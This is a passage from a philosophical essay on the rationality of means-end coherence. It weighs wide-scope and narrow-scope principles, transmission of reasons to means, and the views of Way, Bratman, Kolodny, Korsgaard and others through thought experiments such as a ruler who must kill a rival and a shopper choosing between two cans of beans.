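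A wide-scoper could likewise say that the ruler need not be coherent if coherence takes an intention to murder. But line 1 was supposed to hold for everyone in all circumstances. If the wide-scoper claimed only that there is always *some* reason to be coherent, they would face Way's objection to the weaker narrow-scope principle, that ignoring some reason need not be irrational. And if reasons do pass to necessary means, the ruler still has a reason to intend the killing.

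Deontic logicians, who study the logic of "ought", have a related rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who reject factual detachment often accept a restricted form of it that applies only when the condition is settled or unalterable. Silk notes in *Why ‘Ought’ Detaches* that this sort of inference has been called "unalterability detachment". The restricted rule still seems to imply one odd result of the original, that the ruler ought to intend to stay in power merely because he cannot give up that intention. One can avoid this result by denying that people ought to do things they couldn't fail to do. But that denial doesn't block line 5, since the ruler can fail to intend the killing.

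In *Means-end coherence, stringency, and subjective reasons*, Schroeder argues that the agent's attitude need not be permanently fixed. *The Problem of Conditional Obligation* (DeCew 1978) describes Greenspan's proposal as putting temporal restrictions on statements of obligation, and Schroeder's version also depends on time. Suppose a man believes that he ought to do something. Even if he can change his mind, doing so often takes longer than acting, and until he has changed it, he can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by acting. So during that time he ought to act, and his belief is true. It would follow that people are always right about what they ought to do, as long as they aren't already trying to change their minds.

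This problem is less serious for ends, because giving up an intention doesn't seem to take longer than forming one. A ruler who can decide on the spot to kill his rival can presumably decide just as quickly to abdicate. Schroeder himself thinks these problems are more pressing for conscience than for intentions. The objection to the wide-scope instrumental principle therefore mainly concerns people who cannot give up their ends.

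### Professor Procrastinate

Some philosophers reject line 4 because of a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986). Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he would very probably write it. It seems that Dispatch ought to accept and Procrastinate ought not to, even though accepting is a necessary means to writing the review, which Procrastinate ought to do.

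Benjamin Kiesewetter (2015) defends transmission to necessary means against such cases. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, Procrastinate ought to accept the commission and write the review, and he also ought to decline it. He can't do both, so their view conflicts with a principle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Joint Satisfiability: if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it must be possible for him to do both.

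*Transmission Failures* (2016) explains the appeal of this principle with an example of Broome's. You ought to see the doctor, which would mean taking the day off, but if you took the day off you would watch television instead. Suppose someone tells you that you ought to see the doctor and that, since you won't, you ought to go to work. You can't do both, so you still have to ask which to do. When we deliberate, we are looking for an "ought" that settles this question.

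If Kiesewetter is right, Procrastinate ought to accept the commission and write the review. There is still some sense in advising him to decline, which a wide-scope ought can capture: he ought to be such that he declines if he isn't going to write the review. He could comply with this ought by accepting and writing the review.

Even if Kiesewetter is wrong, these cases don't save the wide-scope principle. Broome suggested the doctor case to Way as a counterexample to transmission, and Way replied that taking the day off is necessary but not sufficient for seeing the doctor. Likewise, accepting the commission is not sufficient for reviewing the book. But if the ruler can't change his end or his belief, intending the killing is both necessary and sufficient for being coherent. The derivation therefore still works if we restrict line 4 to means that are both necessary and sufficient.

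Joint Satisfiability also creates a problem for wide-scopers even without line 4. Presumably the ruler ought not to intend a murder. If he also ought to be coherent, then he cannot do both of the things he ought to do. So someone who wants to keep line 1 must reject Joint Satisfiability as well as line 4, even in its restricted form, which is a lot to give up for a principle about how intentions fit together.

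### What kind of reason there is to be coherent

Way concedes that line 1 is false, but he thinks something close to it is true. He distinguishes object-given reasons for an attitude, which depend on what the attitude is about, from state-given reasons, which depend on the attitude itself, and typically on the benefits of having it. Evidence that God exists would be an object-given reason to believe in God. The possibility that the belief has infinite utility, as in Pascal's wager, is at most a state-given reason. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle applies the distinction to intentions. A billionaire offers you a million dollars for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin. The money is a state-given reason to form the intention, while the fact that the toxin will make you sick is an object-given reason not to.

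Way argues that rationality depends on object-given reasons. If you can't bring yourself to intend to drink the toxin, that is unfortunate but not irrational. So the usefulness of coherence alone can't explain why incoherence is irrational. He suggests instead that the reason to be coherent is the fact that the means is necessary for the end. If you can't ride the rollercoaster without standing in line, that fact counts against intending to ride while not intending to stand in line. The fact is about riding and standing in line, and doesn't depend on the benefits of having well-organized intentions.

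On Way's view, principles like line 4 are plausible for actions and for state-given reasons, but false for object-given reasons. Suppose Harry has good reason to give money to charity, but psychologically can't intend to give unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues about it. Telling them would come after the gift and would only irritate them. Harry has an object-given reason to intend to give but none to intend to tell, because he has no reason to tell, even though he can't have the first intention without the second. The same is true of beliefs. Someone may be able to accept that humans descended from apes only if she also believes that this was part of God's plan. Fossils are evidence for the first belief, but her inability to hold it without the second is not evidence for the second.

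Harry's intention to tell is only a precondition of another intention, while the ruler's intention to kill would itself make him coherent. Way's reply seems to work here too. A man who can't stop believing that the earth is flat, and who knows that a flat earth would have an edge, can be consistent only by believing in the edge, but that isn't evidence that there is one. Similarly, the ruler can be coherent only by intending to kill, but that isn't a reason to kill anyone, so it gives him no object-given reason to intend to kill.

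Setiya also noticed that evidence doesn't transmit from ends to means, and concluded that the demands of instrumental reason are really demands on belief. Way thinks evidence is just one example of how object-given reasons work, so wide-scopers don't have to accept Setiya's conclusion.

But Way's view no longer implies that people always ought to be coherent. Suppose an evil demon will kill you unless you intend some end and do not intend the necessary means. Way's intuition is that you then ought to be incoherent. He therefore claims only that the reason to be coherent outweighs all other *object-given* reasons, and the demon's threat is a state-given reason. On this view, the ruler has a decisive object-given reason to be coherent and presumably another not to intend a murder, and he can't comply with both. This conflict is tolerable if neither reason amounts to an ought, since evidence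 can also be decisive against a belief that someone is unable to give up.

Way also has to explain where the reason comes from. Object-given reasons for intentions usually derive from reasons for actions. But if the ruler can't stay in power without killing his rival, then whatever he does, it will be true that if he stays in power, he kills his rival. Many philosophers think there can be no reason to do what one couldn't fail to do, so on their view the ruler has no reason for action from which the reason for intention could derive. Way replies with the example of a show that starts in an hour, a thousand miles away. On the same view, you have no reason not to see the show, because you can't see it. Yet the fact that you can't see it is plausibly a reason not to *intend* to see it. Even if a billionaire would pay you to intend to see it, there still seems to be a sense in which you shouldn't.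 The example makes Way's proposal more credible, but only by treating the reason for coherence as an unusual sort of reason.

### Whether the reason lapses

Bratman thinks line 1 is false in cases like the ruler's. In his view, we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves, and he says in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* that there is "normally" such a reason in the particular case. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life. That person then has no reason to be coherent there, so there is no reason to transmit to the means.

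This is a natural reply about the smoker, whose addiction leaves him unable to give up his end. But Bratman acknowledges that the smoker would still be irrational if he intended to smoke and didn't intend to buy cigarettes. The rational requirement therefore still applies when the reason to follow it is gone, and wide-scopers who accept this reply must admit that people sometimes have no reason to do what rationality requires.

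The other difficulty is that an agent with an unalterable end may still be governing himself. John Brunero (2010) describes someone who doesn't know that he can't revise his end, and who decides to intend the means after careful reflection. He seems to be governing himself, and if he is, Bratman's view implies that he has a reason to be coherent, which transmits to the means. Bratman could reply that self-governance requires a real ability to change course. But suppose the ruler's end is fixed only because someone would intervene if he wavered, and he never does. He deliberates exactly as he would have if nobody had been there. It is hard to believe that he has a reason to be coherent only when nobody is standing by.

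### Giving up the ought

Wide-scopers can also say that rationality requires the ruler to be coherent without saying that he ought to be. This blocks line 1 of the derivation, whether or not his end is fixed. Way thinks this reply is weaker than it looks. He finds it plausible that people who have all the relevant non-normative information and no false beliefs are rationally required to do only what they ought to do. The ruler might be such a person, because he may be right that he can't keep power without a murder. If so, he ought to be coherent, and the derivation can start again. Wide-scopers who give this reply therefore have to deny that even fully informed people are rationally required to do only what they ought to do.

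Brunero later accepted that incoherence need not go against any reason. As Lee describes this view in *Brunero’s Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, an incoherent agent is irrational because at least one of her attitudes is guaranteed to fail to achieve its constitutive aim, and this isn't a failure of reason. So there is no ought to transmit to the ruler's murderous intention. Lee objects that we can justifiably criticize incoherent people as irrational, and that they can't escape this criticism by saying they have no reason to be coherent.

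## What could make means-end coherence binding

If the student who won't study has no reason to be coherent, it is unclear why she should mind being called irrational. This is a problem for both narrow-scopers and wide-scopers.

Bratman (2016) asks why incoherence in plans should be a fault when incoherence in desires usually is not. People often want an end without wanting the means, or want two things they can't have together. It is hard to see what goes wrong when someone ignores the means to an end she had no good reason to pursue. If the ruler never plans the murder, his incoherence harms nobody and greatly benefits his rival.

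### Being disposed to be coherent

If coherent people get more done, that is at most a reason to be *disposed* to be coherent. As Raz's chess example showed, a useful capacity need not be worth exercising every time. In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero cites Kolodny's similar point about virtues, that the courage a mafioso's crime would display is no reason for him to commit it. Likewise, the ruler might display some competence by finally intending the murder, but that is no reason for him to intend it.

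It isn't even clear that everyone has a reason to be disposed to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kolodny's doubt that this disposition makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do. An incoherent agent can become coherent either by correcting a mistake or by giving up an attitude she should have kept, so the disposition is useful only to people who tend to correct the mistake.

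Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, thinks we have practical reasons to be planners, because plans help limited creatures like us organize our lives and coordinate with others. But he accepts that these reasons don't fully explain why an agent should be coherent on a particular occasion.

A reason that made means-end coherence binding would also have to be strong enough to explain why something is always wrong with an incoherent agent, since people often ignore outweighed reasons without fault. It would have to apply to a combination of beliefs and intentions, although reasons for belief are normally evidence and reasons for intention normally concern what is worth doing. Kolodny adds that considerations of coherence seem to play no part in deliberation. The student believes that she must study because her teacher told her so, not because this belief would fit well with her other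 attitudes.

One could reply that coherence needs no further justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents such as Nicholas Southwood often compare this view with H. A. Prichard's view that it is a mistake to look for a further reason to be moral. The comparison isn't very convincing, because our reason not to torture people seems much more obvious than any reason to keep our intentions coherent. Kolodny calls it "outlandish" to list psychic tidiness alongside friendship and knowledge as something worth having for its own sake.

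### Wasted effort

Jonathan Way (2012) tries to derive a reason for coherence from the effort involved in intending something. Someone who intends to pass a test monitors her progress towards passing and is disposed to take steps towards it. If she won't pass unless she intends to study, and she doesn't intend to study, this effort is wasted. Effort is wasted in this way whenever someone is means-end incoherent and right about the means, so the reason applies in each such case, not just in general. It also doesn't depend on whether the end is good, since a ruler who intends to stay in power but won't do what that requires is wasting his effort too.

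But the wasted effort may be slight. Suppose a psychologist pays the student £100 to go on intending to pass for another hour without intending to study. The money is worth more to the student than the effort, so she has better reason to stay incoherent for the hour, but she is still incoherent. The waste is also a state-given reason, because it is a drawback of *having* the intention. Way defended the wide-scope view in 2010 by appealing to object-given reasons, so he seems to lose that defence if the reason to be coherent is to avoid wasted effort.

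If the reason to be coherent is to avoid wasting effort, this seems to favour the intermediate principle, which leaves the belief about the means outside the requirement. The student can stop wasting effort either by intending to study or by giving up on passing, but if she merely persuades herself that she needn't study, she will go on wasting it. Way's own 2012 proposal is similar. It keeps the choice between giving up the end and intending the means, but applies only when the means is necessary or the agent believes that it is. He thinks it is easier to find a reason for this limited requirement than for one that applies to all agents in all circumstances.

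### Self-governance

Bratman's further reason for coherence is that we have reason to govern our own lives. Brunero illustrates the argument with his son, who intends to go on a bike ride and believes that he will go only if he does his chores. The boy also knows that he won't do them by accident, but he doesn't intend to do them. Bratman's argument applies to him roughly as follows:

1. He governs himself with respect to the bike ride only if there is a place where he stands on it.
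2. If he intends to go but doesn't intend the means he knows to be necessary, there is no clear place where he stands on it.
3. So he governs himself with respect to the bike ride only if he is coherent about it.
4. He has a reason to govern himself.
5. So he has a reason to be coherent about the bike ride.

The idea of a place where one stands comes from Harry Frankfurt. Bratman's thought in line 2 is that the boy seems to include the ride in his plans by intending to go, and to exclude it by not intending to do his chores. Coherence is *part* of the boy's governing himself and not a step towards it, so the argument doesn't depend on whether coherence has good results. The argument also favours the wide-scope principle, since the boy can make it clear where he stands by giving up the ride.

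Brunero objects that the argument yields too few reasons, because incoherent people sometimes have a clear place where they stand. Imagine a father who has spent weeks organizing his daughter's birthday party, has turned down work for it, and would be appalled at the idea of cancelling. He believes that there will be a party only if he now intends to confirm the booking, but he is distracted and hasn't formed that intention. He is means-end incoherent, yet it is clear where he stands on the party. Bratman could insist that the father's *plans* don't clearly favour it, but then having a place where one stands comes close to just meaning being coherent, and it is less obvious that self-governance requires having such a place.

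Brunero also objects that the argument yields too many reasons. Sally would find a career in academic philosophy fulfilling, but she also wants to earn a lot of money in Silicon Valley and give it to charity. She identifies with both aims and has mixed feelings whichever she chooses. If self-governance requires a clear place to stand, in Frankfurt's sense, she seems to have a weighty reason to get rid of her mixed feelings. Yet there need be nothing wrong with her, since there is a lot to be said for both careers.

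Frankfurt would not have seen this as a problem, because he called ambivalence a "disease of the will" and thought it as irrational as believing a contradiction. He argued that ambivalent people undermine their own aims. Brunero grants that they may be less effective, but denies that rationality requires us to take the most effective means. The most effective way for him to change his college's policy might be to get rid of some administrators, but he is not irrational if he lobbies the Faculty Senate instead. Sally can likewise accept being a slightly less single-minded philosopher for the sake of other things she cares about. This seems right, so Bratman needs to explain why incoherence threatens self-governance in a way that ordinary ambivalence doesn't.

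### Ruling out incoherent combinations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Worsnip (2021) tries to avoid these problems by treating facts about coherence as reasons to structure our deliberation in certain ways. When the ruler thinks about what to do, he has reason to exclude the option of keeping his end and his belief about the means while not intending to kill. Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate in a way that respects coherence, and he doesn't derive this reason from coherence's benefits.

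This fits the wide-scope principle well, because the ruler can exclude the combination and then consider his ordinary reasons, which favor abdicating. It also helps with Kolodny's point about deliberation. In chess, the rule against moving into check limits which moves a player compares, rather than being one consideration among others when she compares them. Coherence might similarly limit the options an agent considers.

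But chess players have agreed to play chess, and someone who asks why she should be coherent may not be satisfied to hear that it is fitting to deliberate coherently. It is also unclear how the proposal applies to people who aren't deliberating. The distracted father isn't considering any plan, so he isn't failing to rule out an incoherent one. Worsnip could say that the father is irrational because he has a combination of attitudes that he should reject *if* he deliberated. That gives the right verdict, but the reason it provides is less directly a reason to be coherent now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kiesewetter and MK Daoust among the critics of Worsnip's account.

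### Incoherence as a sign of another mistake

Perhaps agents need no special reason to be coherent. If two clocks show different times, at least one is wrong, but their disagreement isn't an additional fault. Kolodny, Kiesewetter (2017) and Errol Lord (2018) have defended views that treat incoherence similarly. On Kiesewetter's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an agent is structurally irrational if her combination of attitudes guarantees, whatever her situation, that she has at least one attitude that her available reasons don't support. For example, nobody's evidence could support both believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't.

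If rationality requires only that agents respond correctly to reasons, the debate about scope is much less important, because there is no separate requirement of coherence to have a wide or a narrow scope. Asking for a reason to be rational would also make no sense, since nobody needs a further reason to do what she has decisive reason to do.

The view works well for the ruler, who ought not to intend to stay in power if doing so takes a murder, but it has trouble with optional ends. Suppose a shopper ought to take a can of beans, and there are two equally good cans, one on the left and one on the right. She intends to take the left one and correctly believes that she will do so only if she now intends to reach to the left, but she doesn't intend to reach that way. As with the optional trip to the supermarket, each attitude seems fine by itself, since she could just as well take the right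 can, but she is incoherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that some attitude must nevertheless be at fault. Applied to the shopper, it goes like this:

1. If it is not the case that she ought not to believe that taking the left can depends on intending to reach left, then she ought to believe it.
2. If it is not the case that she ought not to intend to take the left can, then she ought to intend to take it.
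3. She ought to intend to take the left can only if she ought to take it.
4. If she ought to take it, and ought to believe that she will take it only if she intends to reach left, then she ought to intend to reach left.
5. So either she ought not to have the belief, or she ought not to have the end, or she ought to intend the means.

The beans case is a counterexample to line 2, because she is permitted to intend to take the left can but it is not true that she ought to.

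Kolodny and Lord can reply, as they did about the supermarket, that her intention breaks the tie. On Kolodny's version, her intention matters because it is evidence of what she will do. He thinks that a reason for an end is a reason for a means only if taking the means has some chance of helping to bring about the end, and that a better chance makes the reason stronger. Reaching left is more likely to get the shopper some beans if she follows through, and her intention is evidence that she will.

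*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* explains why this reply is attractive and then argues against it. Suppose you could spend the afternoon visiting a friend north of the river or seeing a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Crossing the river would be pointless if you intended to see the exhibition, so your reason to cross seems to depend on your intentions. Now suppose that one of two incompatible ends is much better than the other, and you choose the worse one. You expect to take the later steps towards the end you chose, but not those towards the better one. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* argues that, on Kolodny's view, you then have more reason to take the first step towards the worse end, and that you have bootstrapped this extra reason just by choosing badly.

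Kolodny could say that he needs intentions to break ties only when neither end is better. In the other cases, the agent already ought not to have the bad end. But nothing in his explanation limits it to ties, because a stubborn person's intention to do something foolish predicts what that person will do just as well. So the reply accounts for the beans case only by accepting that bad intentions can also strengthen our reasons.

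### Judging intentions together

Kiesewetter deals with optional ends differently. He appeals to economical reasons, which count against keeping an intention that one won't carry out, because doing so risks wasting resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more detailed argument of this kind, on which we should evaluate intentions together and not one at a time. The reasons for one intention can depend on what else the agent intends. For example, if you intend to water the garden this afternoon, you have less reason to intend to dry the laundry outside. The argument applies to the shopper as follows:

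1. She doesn't intend to reach left, so she ought to believe that she doesn't.
2. She ought to believe that she will take the left can only if she intends to reach left.
3. So she ought to believe that she won't take the left can.
4. If so, intending to take it is pointless, and she has no reason to intend it.
5. There is always some reason not to intend something, because intentions have costs.
6. So she has more reason to have neither intention than to intend the end without the means.

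The argument implies only that she always has a better option than her present combination of intentions. It doesn't imply that she should have neither intention, since having both may be better still. The argument therefore applies to the bean example without requiring the left can to be better than the right one.

Line 1 is doubtful, because people often fail to notice that they lack an intention. The distracted father may have no evidence that he hasn't decided to confirm the booking, and may even vaguely think he has. If so, it is not obvious that he ought to believe there won't be a party, or that his intention to hold one is pointless.

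The argument is also less simple than the original view. The shopper's fault now lies in a combination of attitudes that is worse than some alternative, rather than in any single attitude. This is close to Way's explanation in terms of wasted effort, and to the wide-scope claim that attitudes can be irrational together without being irrational separately. All that remains of the reduction is the idea that ordinary reasons, such as costs, explain why the combination is bad.

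It is also hard for these views to explain why an agent seems to satisfy a requirement by becoming coherent in the wrong way. Suppose the student ought to intend to pass and ought to intend to study, but she gives up both her end and her belief about the means. She is now coherent, but she still lacks the intentions she ought to have. One could say that being coherent is a necessary condition of having the right attitudes, and that she ought to fulfil any necessary condition of doing what she ought. But similar reasoning implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it, so you do something you ought to do by burning it. Worse, another necessary condition of intending to study is that she either intends to study or is incoherent, and she could fulfil that condition by remaining incoherent.

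Brunero's later view, that incoherence guarantees that one of the agent's attitudes will fail to achieve its aim, handles the example of the beans better. If the shopper's belief about the means is true and she doesn't intend to reach left, her intention to take the left can will fail, even though the cans are equally good. The view also fits the wide-scope principle, because the failure might be in her belief or her intention. Fink, along with Samuel Fullhart and Camilo Martinez, has extended the idea to coherence in general. One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it doesn't obviously cover akrasia. A man can correctly believe that he ought to visit his mother without intending to go, and his belief still achieves its aim. This isn't a problem if we want to explain only means-end coherence. But we still need to know why the shopper should do something about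 an intention that is going to fail. One possible answer is that she has a reason not to waste her effort.

### Whether the authority of coherence is only apparent

In *Why Be Rational?*, Kolodny offers another explanation, which he calls the transparency account: rational requirements seem to have authority because of what the agent already believes about her reasons. Suppose the student believes she has conclusive reason to study. A friend who tells her it would be irrational not to study is only reminding her of her own view. To her, there seems to be a reason to comply, namely whatever reason she thinks she has to study. But she may be wrong, so it doesn't follow that there is one.

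This is simplest for akrasia, where the agent has a belief about what she ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the further steps Kolodny needs to extend it to means-end coherence. An incoherent agent can know that she is incoherent and that some specific change is therefore called for, so she ought to work out which one. Once she has formed a view, she has a belief about what she ought to do, and rationality requires her to act on it. If the student decides that she ought to give up on passing, she must give up on it, and she will think she has good reason to do so.

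The transparency account doesn't fit the woman who knows that she should give up killing her boss but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee. She seems to satisfy some requirement, but the account doesn't let us identify which one. The case of the beans is also a problem. The shopper needn't think that she ought to take the left can or reach for it, so she may be incoherent without going against any belief about her reasons. Even if she ought to have formed such a belief once she noticed the problem, her only fault so far is that she hasn't thought about it, and this seems too weak a criticism of someone who intends to take a can but doesn't intend to reach for it.

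Others have objected that the account explains only how rationality seems to the agent herself. Calling the ruler irrational for neglecting his plans sounds like a criticism whether or not he agrees with us about anything, so we can't explain why it does by saying that he already accepts it.

The transparency account favours narrow scope in one way, since Kolodny's underlying requirement is that if you believe you have conclusive reason to do something, rationality requires you to do it. But this doesn't support the narrow-scope *means-end* principle. If the ruler judges that he ought to abdicate, the account requires him to abdicate, although he still has his end and his belief about the means. What he must do depends on his judgement about his reasons, so his end doesn't directly require him to commit the murder.

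Theories like Schroeder's do slightly better. They make rationality depend on the reasons the agent would have if her beliefs were true, so she needn't have any beliefs about reasons. But they too have difficulty with the shopper. If all her beliefs are true, the cans are equally good, so she has no decisive reason to reach left rather than right unless her intention gives her one.

### Incoherent intentions as incoherent beliefs

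Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so it is easier to see what is wrong with them than with inconsistent plans. Cognitivists about instrumental rationality therefore try to show that a means-end incoherent agent also has incoherent beliefs. They think that intending involves belief, and that requirements on those beliefs explain the requirements on intentions.

On the strongest version, which Setiya defends, someone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. The student therefore believes the first two of these propositions:

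1. I will pass.
2. If I will pass, I intend to study.
3. So, I intend to study.

Rationality plausibly requires people to believe what follows from their beliefs by modus ponens, at least in simple cases like this. So the student must believe line 3 or give up line 1 or line 2. If she gives up line 1, she no longer intends to pass, and if she gives up line 2, she no longer has the belief about the means.

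The gap is between believing line 3 and intending to study. She might falsely believe that she intends to study, and then her beliefs would be coherent but she would still be means-end incoherent. Leaving her intentions out of line 2, so that it becomes "if she will pass, she will study", doesn't close the gap. To have coherent beliefs, she would then need only to believe that she will study, and people can expect to take a means without intending to take it. The traveller who relies on her neighbour's donkey believes that she will wake at six and has no need to intend it. Including the intention in line 2 correctly excludes such cases, but it brings back the problem of false beliefs about one's own intentions.

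Setiya answers that the false belief is itself irrational in this context. Bratman and Brunero both criticize this strategy. Having a false belief is not usually a form of incoherence, and people do make mistakes about their own plans. In one of Bratman's examples, someone who now intends to go shopping on Thursday has temporarily forgotten that he changed his mind, and believes that he intends to go on Friday. He may not believe that he will go on Thursday, which also makes it doubtful that intending always involves expecting to succeed.

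R. Jay Wallace relies on a weaker claim, that someone who intends an end believes that it is *possible* for her to achieve it. His argument begins from the missing intention:

1. I do not intend to study.
2. If I do not intend to study, it is not possible for me to pass.
3. So, it is not possible for me to pass.
4. It is possible for me to pass.

The student believes line 4 because she intends to pass. If she also believes the first two lines and draws the obvious conclusion, she contradicts herself. This argument doesn't require her to expect to succeed, so it allows for Bratman's absent-minded cyclist. But if she hasn't noticed that she doesn't intend to study, she need not believe line 1. Wallace replies that although nobody has to keep track of everything she doesn't intend, rationality may require the student to be aware of it here. That sounds plausible for someone with a test on Friday.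 It is less clear that this is purely a requirement on belief, since the obvious reason for her to keep track of the intention to study is that she needs that intention in order to pass.

The weaker claim also fails to explain what is wrong with conflicting intentions. Someone who intends both to go to a game tonight and not to go is plainly irrational. But on Wallace's account, he believes that it is possible for him to go and possible for him not to go, and both beliefs may well be true.

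Robert Binkley proposed a still weaker version in 1965, that someone who intends to do something doesn't believe she won't do it. If the student knows that she doesn't intend to study, and that she won't pass without intending to, she should conclude that she won't pass. But she can't believe this while she intends to pass. Even this version may be too strong. Richard Holton uses G. E. M. Anscombe's case of a man who is certain he will break down under torture but is determined not to. If he really intends not to break down, then people can intend to do things they believe they won't do.

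Binkley's version also makes the requirement on belief wide in scope, but the evidence always favours satisfying it by giving up the end, which is the opposite of what narrow-scopers recommend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when beliefs conflict, we should normally keep the ones with the best evidence. The student has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to study and, we can suppose, that passing depends on studying. So the rational response is to conclude that she won't pass, and thereby give up the end. A cognitivist can reply that she is free to form the intention to study, which would change the evidence. This is surely true, but the requirements on belief don't require her to change the evidence, even though intending to study is often the most sensible thing to do.

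Even if we could repair these arguments, cognitivism may only replace the question of why means-end coherence matters with the question of why coherent beliefs matter. That might seem like an advantage, because everyone needs requirements on belief anyway, but Raz doubts whether there is always a change that someone with inconsistent beliefs ought to make. For example, a person puzzled by the sorites paradox, about how many grains make a heap, may have good grounds for each of several claims that can't all be true.

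### Pressures instead of requirements

Daniel Fogal (2020) questions the assumption that there are strict requirements to explain. He proposes that our attitudes exert rational pressure on one another, and that this pressure, like reasons, can be stronger or weaker. Whether an attitude is structurally rational depends on the overall balance of these pressures. The ruler's end and his belief about the means press him to intend the killing, while his belief that murder is wrong presses him not to. If the pressure from his moral belief is greater, it isn't structurally rational for him to intend the killing, although the pressure from his end remains.

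The pressure Fogal describes explains why the end seems to favour the means in particular, which made the narrow-scope principle attractive. But the pressure can be outweighed, so we can't detach a requirement to kill. Fogal's view resembles Shpall's proposal that ends commit us to means without requiring us to take them. Unlike wide-scopers, Fogal abandons the general prohibition on incoherent combinations, so it matters less where "rationality requires" goes in the formula.

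According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics of general requirements point to agents who can't tell what their own attitudes are. The distracted father may be one of them. A strict requirement implies that he is irrational as soon as he has the wrong combination of attitudes, even if he has had no opportunity to notice. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio proposes instead that incoherent people are irrational when they manifest bad dispositions, which conflict with being good at following the norms that apply to them. On this view, one could criticize someone who habitually forgets his plans without calling every incoherent combination of attitudes irrational.

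Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, also allows for pressures as well as requirements, and leaves open whether the requirements would be wide or narrow. He adds that an account of instrumental rationality should say what the agent must intend *because* she has the end, not merely what she must intend if she has it. Passengers on a plane should be pleasant to their neighbours, for example, but not because they are on a plane. A principle can therefore be true of everyone who has an end without explaining why they should take the means.

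Sylvan thinks we can do without instrumental rationality, because much of the reasoning that philosophers call instrumental is really about something else. Suppose you intend to respect your flatmate's privacy and so decide to knock before going in. Knocking is what respecting her privacy consists in on this occasion, not a tool for producing some further state of affairs. But you would still be incoherent if you intended to respect her privacy, believed that you would do so only if you now intended to knock, and didn't intend to knock. So there is still a connection between the two intentions to explain, even if Sylvan is right about what explains it.

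The main difficulty for Fogal is that means-end incoherence seems unacceptable even when the pressures are weak or opposed. If the ruler's conscience outweighs his end, it is rational for him not to intend the killing. But if he still intends to stay in power, and still believes he can't without intending the killing, something is wrong with him. Fogal can say that the same pressures count against keeping the end, so the ruler should abdicate. To cover every case, though, every incoherent combination would have to include at least one attitude with enough pressure against it. The shopper is again a hard case, because her reasons for choosing the left can were never strong, yet she just as clearly can't sensibly intend to take it without intending to reach for it.

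## Whether an agent that ignores the means still has the end

The shopper's only reason to reach left may be that she intends to take the left can, and perhaps she needs no other, because someone who isn't going to reach for a can doesn't really intend to take it. On constitutive views of instrumental rationality, taking the means is part of having an end. If so, asking why people with ends should take the means may be like asking why bachelors should be unmarried.

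### Willing an end as a commitment

Kant's claim that the principle is analytic suggests a constitutive view, and Korsgaard (1997) defends one in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. She criticizes two alternatives. Rationalists think it is just true that we ought to take the means to our ends, but in her view they can't explain how this truth would motivate anyone. Empiricists such as Hume have less trouble with motivation, because they think our ends come from our desires, but she argues that they can't explain how the principle could guide us. If a student's end is whatever she is most strongly moved to pursue, then when she watches television instead of studying, she isn't neglecting her end, because her end is to watch television.

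On Korsgaard's own view, to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about. The student making sure that she passes has to differ from some desire in her causing her to pass. If she intended to pass only until she felt like doing something else, the two would be the same, since her strongest desire alone would determine what she did. So in willing to pass she makes a kind of law for herself, and she can't do that while leaving herself free to ignore what passing takes. This is why Korsgaard thinks the authority of the instrumental principle comes from autonomy, our capacity to bind ourselves.

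Korsgaard also argues that an agent can be required to pursue her ends effectively only if she is required to have certain ends. Otherwise, the student who doesn't study might just have lost interest in passing. We can show that she has made a mistake only if her end has some authority that doesn't depend on her continuing interest.

This is hard to reconcile with the example of the cans of beans. Nothing requires the shopper to take the left can, but she is still incoherent if she intends to take it and doesn't intend to reach left. Korsgaard could say that the shopper is required to feed herself, but the can on the right would serve that end just as well.

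R. Jay Wallace raises a different problem in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001). He argues that if willing something means endorsing a normative principle, we can't make sense of akrasia. A ruler who is sure he ought to abdicate but intends to stay seems to have the end of staying in power without endorsing any principle in favour of it.

### The dilemma for constitutive views

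If having an end guarantees intending whatever means one believes necessary, then, as on Finlay's view, nobody can violate the instrumental principle. The principle would describe what agents do rather than what they ought to do. Korsgaard can't accept this result, because she makes much the same objection to the empiricists.

Suppose instead that agents must *generally* take the means to their ends. This is plausible, since it is hard to see how a creature that never took the means to anything could have ends at all. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with the student when she doesn't study, because she has caught buses, cooked dinners and passed other tests, and one failure won't stop her from being an agent. Similarly, nobody could learn a language from people who never spoke truly, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lie.

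Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, accepts the first half of the dilemma and concludes that the principle isn't a norm. First, Lee calls an attitude occurrent when the agent is using it in thought or action, whether or not she is aware of it. If the student is using both her intention to pass and her belief that passing depends on her intending to study, Lee thinks she must also intend to study, because it would be unintelligible to say that she didn't. Second, Lee thinks the requirement applies only when all the relevant attitudes are occurrent. Calling someone irrational criticizes her personally, much as blaming her would, and a person whose intention is dormant isn't necessarily open to this criticism. So people satisfy the requirement whenever it applies to them, though they can still be irrational by responding badly to their reasons.

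The second step is the weaker one. We criticize the father who forgets his daughter's party, and Lee can say that the father is responding badly to his reasons, since he has good reason to remember it. But a scatterbrained ruler who forgets to arrange a murder has no good reason to remember it, and he too seems to have made a mistake. Lee would have to say either that this lapse isn't irrational or that we can't criticize the ruler for it.

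### A disposition to revise

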